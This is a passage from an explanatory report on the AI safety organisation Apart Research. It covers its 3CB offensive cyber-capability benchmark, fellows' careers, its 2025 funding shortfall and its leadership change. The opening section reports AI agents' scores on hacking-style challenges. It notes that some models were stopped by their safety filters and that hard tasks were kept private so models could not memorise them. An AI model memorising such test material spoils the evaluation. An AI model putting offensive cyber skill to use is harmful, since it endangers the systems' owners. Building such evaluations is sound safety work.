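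Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75%, GPT-4o 73% and Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download, 69%, according to a post by Ng, Anurin and colleagues. These results are for 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones. Scores depended heavily on how the team ran the test. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in XML than in JSON, two ways of formatting structured text. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly because their safety filters kept stopping them. A low score could therefore result from a poor set-up or safety filters as easily as from a lack of skill.

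A task the team had expected to be very easy, finding a plain-text password in a long list of past commands, had one of the lowest completion rates, at 3%. The team called its challenges toy tasks compared with real attacks and did not claim that the results carried over to the real world. It kept four of the hardest challenges private, partly so that attackers couldn't train agents on them and partly to check later whether models had memorised the public ones.

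The team had built its own software to run the tests, but the UK government's AI safety institute soon released Inspect, a tool that made it nearly obsolete. In late 2024 Apart Research asked for money to move the work to Inspect and make it "a permanent part" of the institute's risk evaluations. 3CB is now listed in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, as *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*. Anyone can run it from there, but the listing is weaker evidence that the institute relies on 3CB than a record of its use would be. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents and cybersecurity, includes 3CB among the tests of offensive skill.

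### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

Apart's case to donors depends on its participants' careers as well as on papers. Around the turn of 2023–24, a reviewer questioned this case on Manifund, a website where projects ask for money and donors comment in public. The reviewer asked how, if someone took part in a hackathon or fellowship and later got a research job at Oxford, a donor could know that the person wouldn't have found something just as good without Apart. The reviewer also wondered whether funding individuals directly would be more efficient.

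Apart Research answered that a peer-reviewed paper, especially as first author, is nearly necessary for most research careers. Fellows had reported that interviewers spent most of the time on their Apart project. Apart also argued that fellows were less likely to turn a hackathon project into such a paper on their own. It admitted that evidence for this was "harder to come by" and offered only the fellows' belief that they couldn't have done as well without help. As for funding individuals, Apart said its hackathons found talented people whom other funders would miss.

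The second step is the one that matters, and Apart's selection makes it harder to establish. If a programme admits only the best few per cent of teams, its graduates are likely to do well even if it teaches them nothing. Apart could learn more by following the teams that narrowly missed the Studio or the fellowship. It already has judges' scores for the hackathon reports, and if teams just above the cutoff later did much better than those just below it, Apart's help would be a likelier explanation than talent.

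By November 2025 Apart counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. It doesn't say how many of these people were fellows and how many had only attended a hackathon, so the number can't be turned into a success rate. The individual stories give a better idea of what Apart may have contributed:

- Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no AI experience. He went on to write five papers and work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and at Martian, an AI company. While still a fellow, he predicted that if he got a job in the field, it would be because of Apart Lab.
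- Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at the AI developer Anthropic, estimated that the fellowship had saved him 1.5 to 2 years.
- Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security, and traces all her work in AI security back to Apart.
- Sami Jawhar, one of the DarkBench team, joined METR "largely due to an Apart hackathon project", in Apart's words.
- Joseph Miller, who became a full-time interpretability researcher, said the hackathons had "substantially accelerated / partly caused" the change.

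Quirke is the strongest case, because he started furthest from the field. Marks and Miller mostly describe entering it sooner, which still matters if AI is advancing quickly. Others had help from several programmes. Nora Petrova, for example, credits the hackathons with leading her to apply to LASR Labs, a research programme in London, where she co-wrote a paper before joining Apart's fellowship. The hackathon clearly led to Hoelscher-Obermaier's paper and brought him to Apart, but as a physicist with years of experience in AI engineering, he might well have found another way into the field.

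Apart chose these stories from thousands of participants, and people who got little out of the programmes had less reason to write testimonials. In a broader survey that Apart reported in late 2024, hackathon participants rated the event's effect on their decision to pursue a career in AI safety at only 5.7 out of 10, but rated their likelihood of recommending the hackathons at 8.9.

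## The 2025 funding crisis and the change of chief executive

By spring 2025 Apart had a budget for eight full-time posts but only enough money to last until June. It could still find sponsors for hackathons and particular research projects, but it was short of general support, meaning grants that a non-profit can spend on whatever it needs, including the salaries of programme staff.

### Event money and general support

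Early on, Open Philanthropy gave Apart two grants totaling $130,050 for four hackathons, or about $32,500 per hackathon. The Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, lists one of the grants under 2022, at about $89,000. Later events had many smaller sponsors, and the cloud company Lambda Labs gave research teams $5,000 worth of computing each.

In 2025, Kran answered a donor's question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. He wrote that money for specific research was also fairly easy to get. Many foundations and companies offered it. But a sponsor who pays for prizes or a single study doesn't usually pay for the project manager who guides a dozen teams, or for the months when a team is between projects.

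Kran said Apart depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for general support. SFF recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn to make. Its recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, discuss their estimates and revise them. A calculation then turns the estimates into grant sizes, which Tallinn can adjust. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $294,000 for general support of Apart, payable through Apart's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. It also lists $204,000 for METR and $639,000 for MATS Research, the mentoring programme formerly called SERI MATS.

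Open Philanthropy made a further grant of $161,280 in January 2025. In its appeal that spring, Apart Research said it had raised about $680,000 over the previous twelve months from SFF, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If that total includes both grants in full, they account for about $455,000 of it, and most of the remaining $225,000 probably came from the Tactical Opportunities Fund. LTFF, the Foresight Institute and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, had given money earlier. Individuals had also donated through Manifund since at least 2023.

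### The appeal

In a late-2024 proposal, Apart Research said it was raising a funding round to run the lab through 2025 and 2026. Its fellowship had grown from 17 fellows in the first quarter of 2024 to 35 in the third. But Apart asked small donors mainly to fund extras, such as $7,000 to $25,000 for a better website and documentation, or $20,000 to send a second member of each team to conferences. The proposal gave little sign that Apart might have to let its whole staff go six months later.

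In May 2025 Apart announced that its funding would run out in June and asked for $954,800 to cover twelve months, or about $79,600 a month. Apart Research divided the budget as follows:

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight full-time posts | $691,200 | 72% |
| Travel, conferences, meals and accommodation | $102,000 | 11% |
| Research software and other direct programme costs | $54,000 | 6% |
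| Office, subscriptions and other running costs | $60,000 | 6% |
| Fiscal sponsor | $47,600 | 5% |

Apart put the staff share at 73%, probably to make its rounded figures add up to 100. The average post cost $86,400 a year.

It also set four milestones. With $120,000, about six weeks of the full budget, it would have to cut staff and all its programmes, but could keep some presence in the field and work on automated tools. $238,700 would pay for three months of research and events, and $477,400 would last until the end of the year. Only the full amount would fund the programmes well into 2026.

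Apart told smaller donors that $5,000 would support one fellow, including conference attendance, and $200 would pay for three hackathon participants. In late 2024 it had quoted about $3,000 per fellow and as little as $30 per participant. The $3,000 covered only direct costs, so the newer figure is probably closer to the full cost of a fellow, including staff time.

The campaign started slowly on Manifund. At one point ten people had offered a total of $346, in amounts from $10 to $60. One of them was Jord Nguyen, whose hackathon project had become DarkBench. Apart couldn't collect the money until the offers totaled $10,000.

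The final total was $619,921, about 65% of the goal and well above the year-end milestone. At the budgeted rate, this would fund Apart at its existing size for 7.8 months, or until late February 2026 if it began spending the money on 1 July 2025.

It is unclear how much of this came from the public. Apart told Manifund readers that the running total on its website included money from other sources, which could be anything from card donations to institutional grants. If everyone had given about as much as the first ten donors, raising the whole sum would have taken about 18,000 people, so a few large gifts probably made up most of it.

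### Why the money ran out

A donor who had taken part in a hackathon and given Apart about $300 the previous December posted *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The donor asked whether major funders had withdrawn, why Apart seemed to have no cash reserve, and whether it had hired eight people too quickly.

Kran replied that the immediate cause was a rejection from LTFF. Apart had felt confident about its application because it had done better than expected with its previous grant, but it hadn't realised that LTFF was short of money. He said the application was the second-highest rated of those Apart's contact at the fund was handling, and that LTFF turned it down only because it was too large. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped, and Kran thought its staff had never looked closely enough at Apart's applications or given Apart a chance to answer their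 doubts. He added that slow decisions by funders then left little time for a public campaign.

One commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had pulled out and that other funders had followed. The commenter believed the same had happened to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The commenter marked this as unconfirmed, and another reader disputed the story about the Center. The reply about Apart was that "OP has not pulled any funding" and that Open Philanthropy's grants had been "pivotal" but only a minority of Apart's income. This is consistent with the January grant, which was about 24% of the $680,000 that Apart had raised in a year. By this account, Apart had planned around new grants that didn't arrive, but lost none that it already had.

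Apart had hired too fast for the income it could count on, even if the work justified the posts. The eight posts alone would cost $691,200, slightly more than Apart had raised from all its main funders in the previous twelve months. Kran conceded that Apart had expanded on the assumption that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and that it might have been better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. In Apart's defence, he said the budget had grown by no more than 50% in a year and that the speed of AI development was a reason to grow.

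Kran didn't directly explain the missing reserve. Apart's late start on serious fundraising may be part of the reason. Around the turn of 2023–24, it told a Manifund reviewer that for much of 2023 its team of two had lacked the capacity to expand its programmes and raise the money to do so. By then it had grown to four full-time-equivalent staff, and its spring 2025 budget covered eight, so rising salary costs may have taken much of what it could have saved.

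He listed several other things Apart could have done better. It should have kept track of its funders' own finances and relied less on past grants to predict new ones. It had also expected money for AI safety to grow as AI became more capable. Its staff should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where they could meet grantmakers, and should have started courting donors outside AI safety, a process he thought usually takes two years. Apart had underestimated how much funders cared about personal stories and included too few in its applications.

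Even so, Kran concluded that "we've acted as well as we could", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his answer. He also called the campaign's late launch a minor point. But the campaign had only a few weeks to raise nearly $1 million and had $346 pledged on Manifund, so an earlier start would surely have helped.

Kran also discussed the funding system. AI safety groups depend on very few funders, and he said others had faced similar funding gaps since 2023 without making them public. He thought early money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had made people too willing to close a project when Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. Non-profits in other fields spend years courting wealthy donors and running public campaigns. Cuts to US government science funding had also sent more researchers to private foundations.

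Kran argued that a rejection is little evidence of whether an idea is good, and pointed out that 40 of the 60 investors Amazon approached early on had turned it down. That example is weak because Amazon is famous for having succeeded, and investors also turned down many companies that deserved rejection. The high rating he reported from LTFF is better evidence because it concerns Apart's own application.

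Neither LTFF nor Open Philanthropy seems to have explained its decisions publicly, so only Kran's account is available. He said funders had "uncertainties" but not what they were. He thought three misunderstandings had hurt Apart: that it mainly trained undergraduates, that it only ran hackathons, and that it focused on interpretability. By his rough estimate, 30–40% of hackathon participants were mid-career technical people, and Apart's staff spent most of their hours on the lab. If funders held these views, clearer applications might have helped. But they may also have doubted the research, or whether Apart made a difference to how well its fellows did, and better publicity wouldn't have settled those doubts.

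### Kran steps back

During the same weeks, Kran was leaving the day-to-day running of Apart. He is listed variously as co-director, adviser, and chairman of the board on Apart's pages from this period. The Manifund appeal listed him as "Co-founder and advisor", although he was the one answering for Apart's finances on the forum.

Apart Research explained the change most clearly in a Manifund comment to a supporter named Austin, probably Austin Chen, who approves projects on the site. It wrote that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and that his main task was to work with the other board members, Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jaime Raldúa, to find a replacement. Kran most likely planned at first to step back to an advisory role, then stayed on as interim chief executive because Apart had no successor ready. The older titles may simply have been out of date.

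The team was also planning changes to its programmes, including more frequent hackathons, quarterly research workshops and a different approach to academic work.

### Seldon

Kran was leaving to build Seldon, a San Francisco accelerator for startups working on AI security and ways to check that AI systems are safe. An accelerator gives a group of young companies money and advice over a few months, usually in return for shares. Kran founded Seldon with Finn Metz, who was advising Apart on operations and funding. Seldon Labs is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a social purpose.

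Apart called Seldon a "for-profit sister organization" with the same mission. Apart would keep to doing accessible research for the public good and helping mid-career people enter the field, while Seldon would help security technology grow at the speed of a business.

In practice, Apart and Seldon overlapped quite a lot. Of the five advisers named in Apart's 2025 appeal, Kran and Metz founded Seldon, and Eric Ries and Nick Fitz also advised it. Seldon's first group of companies included Lucid Computing, which held a hackathon with Apart in early 2026 and offered strong participants job interviews. Kran later listed what Seldon had done for its startups, including hiring help "through the Apart network" and a 1,000-person hackathon, probably the one Apart ran with BlueDot Impact in November 2025.

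These links may well benefit participants by giving them a chance at a job. But Apart's donors could end up paying to find staff for companies in which Seldon has a financial interest. In mid-2025, the chairman of Apart's board was also a co-founder of Seldon. In its reply to Austin, Apart did not say how its board would handle such conflicts. The two groups also shared a funder, SFF, from which Seldon reported receiving $53,000.

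Seldon sought investment for a second group of companies on its own Manifund page, and the comments there were mostly friendly. Chen approved the project and praised Kran and Metz. Akshyae Singh vouched for them, saying they moved fast and understood the market. But Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French group CeSIA, asked what difference Seldon had made to its first companies, which had together raised more than $10 million.

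Kran answered that Seldon had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies, a much more modest claim than the $10 million and easier to check. He said one of them, Workshop Labs, had credited Seldon with the success of its funding round. He also said Seldon had blocked an investor who, by his guess, might have had a 40% chance of ruining a company's mission within two years. He acknowledged that Seldon had done less to change the companies' strategic direction, because their founders already had strong opinions.

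Kran has stayed with Seldon since. In April 2026 he and Metz hosted the second group's demo day, where six teams were due to present, according to Seldon Lab.

### Raldúa takes over

Jaime Raldúa (or Jaime Raldúa Veuthey) succeeded Kran as chief executive. He had more than eight years' experience in machine-learning engineering and was Apart's research engineer when the campaign began. The exact date of his appointment is uncertain. Kran was still looking for a successor in mid-2025, but Raldúa had probably taken over by late November, when Apart was calling Kran "our previous CEO". Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua* describes him as chief executive in 2026.

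The new chief executive took over a much smaller organisation. In November 2025 Apart Research had about four full-time staff, half the number in its spring budget. If the average cost per employee and other spending stayed the same, a year would cost $609,200, almost exactly what the campaign had raised. With the budgeted staff, that money would have lasted less than eight months. Apart hasn't said that it chose its size to match the funds.

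Apart said it was working at capacity and had to turn away qualified applicants. It asked for money for three posts in 2026:

- about $80,000 for a communications specialist
- about $90,000 for another research project manager, so that more hackathon teams could enter the Studio and fellowship
- about $100,000 for an engineer to build prototypes and help teams scale up their experiments

The first of these addressed one of Kran's criticisms, that Apart had told too few people about its work. Together the posts would have cost $270,000, much less than Apart had sought in its spring appeal. Apart also put the cost of supporting someone in the Studio at about $1,000 and kept its figure for a fellow at $5,000. It said partners would at least match each amount in free computing.

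Apart was also looking for income elsewhere. It had applied for a European Union contract on AI evaluations to support a team of former participants, and had helped another team win £60,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute. That grant went to the team, so it did little to cover Apart's own salaries.

It is unclear whether Apart filled the three posts, or what its total staff and budget are for 2026. Hoelscher-Obermaier was still organising hackathons with Raldúa in April, and Kamil was running operations. Partners now share more of the work, and sometimes the cost, of hackathons and fellowships. The money from the 2025 campaign would have run out around July 2026 even with only four staff. Apart was still running events that autumn and has another planned for December, so it must have found more money, though the amount and source are unclear.
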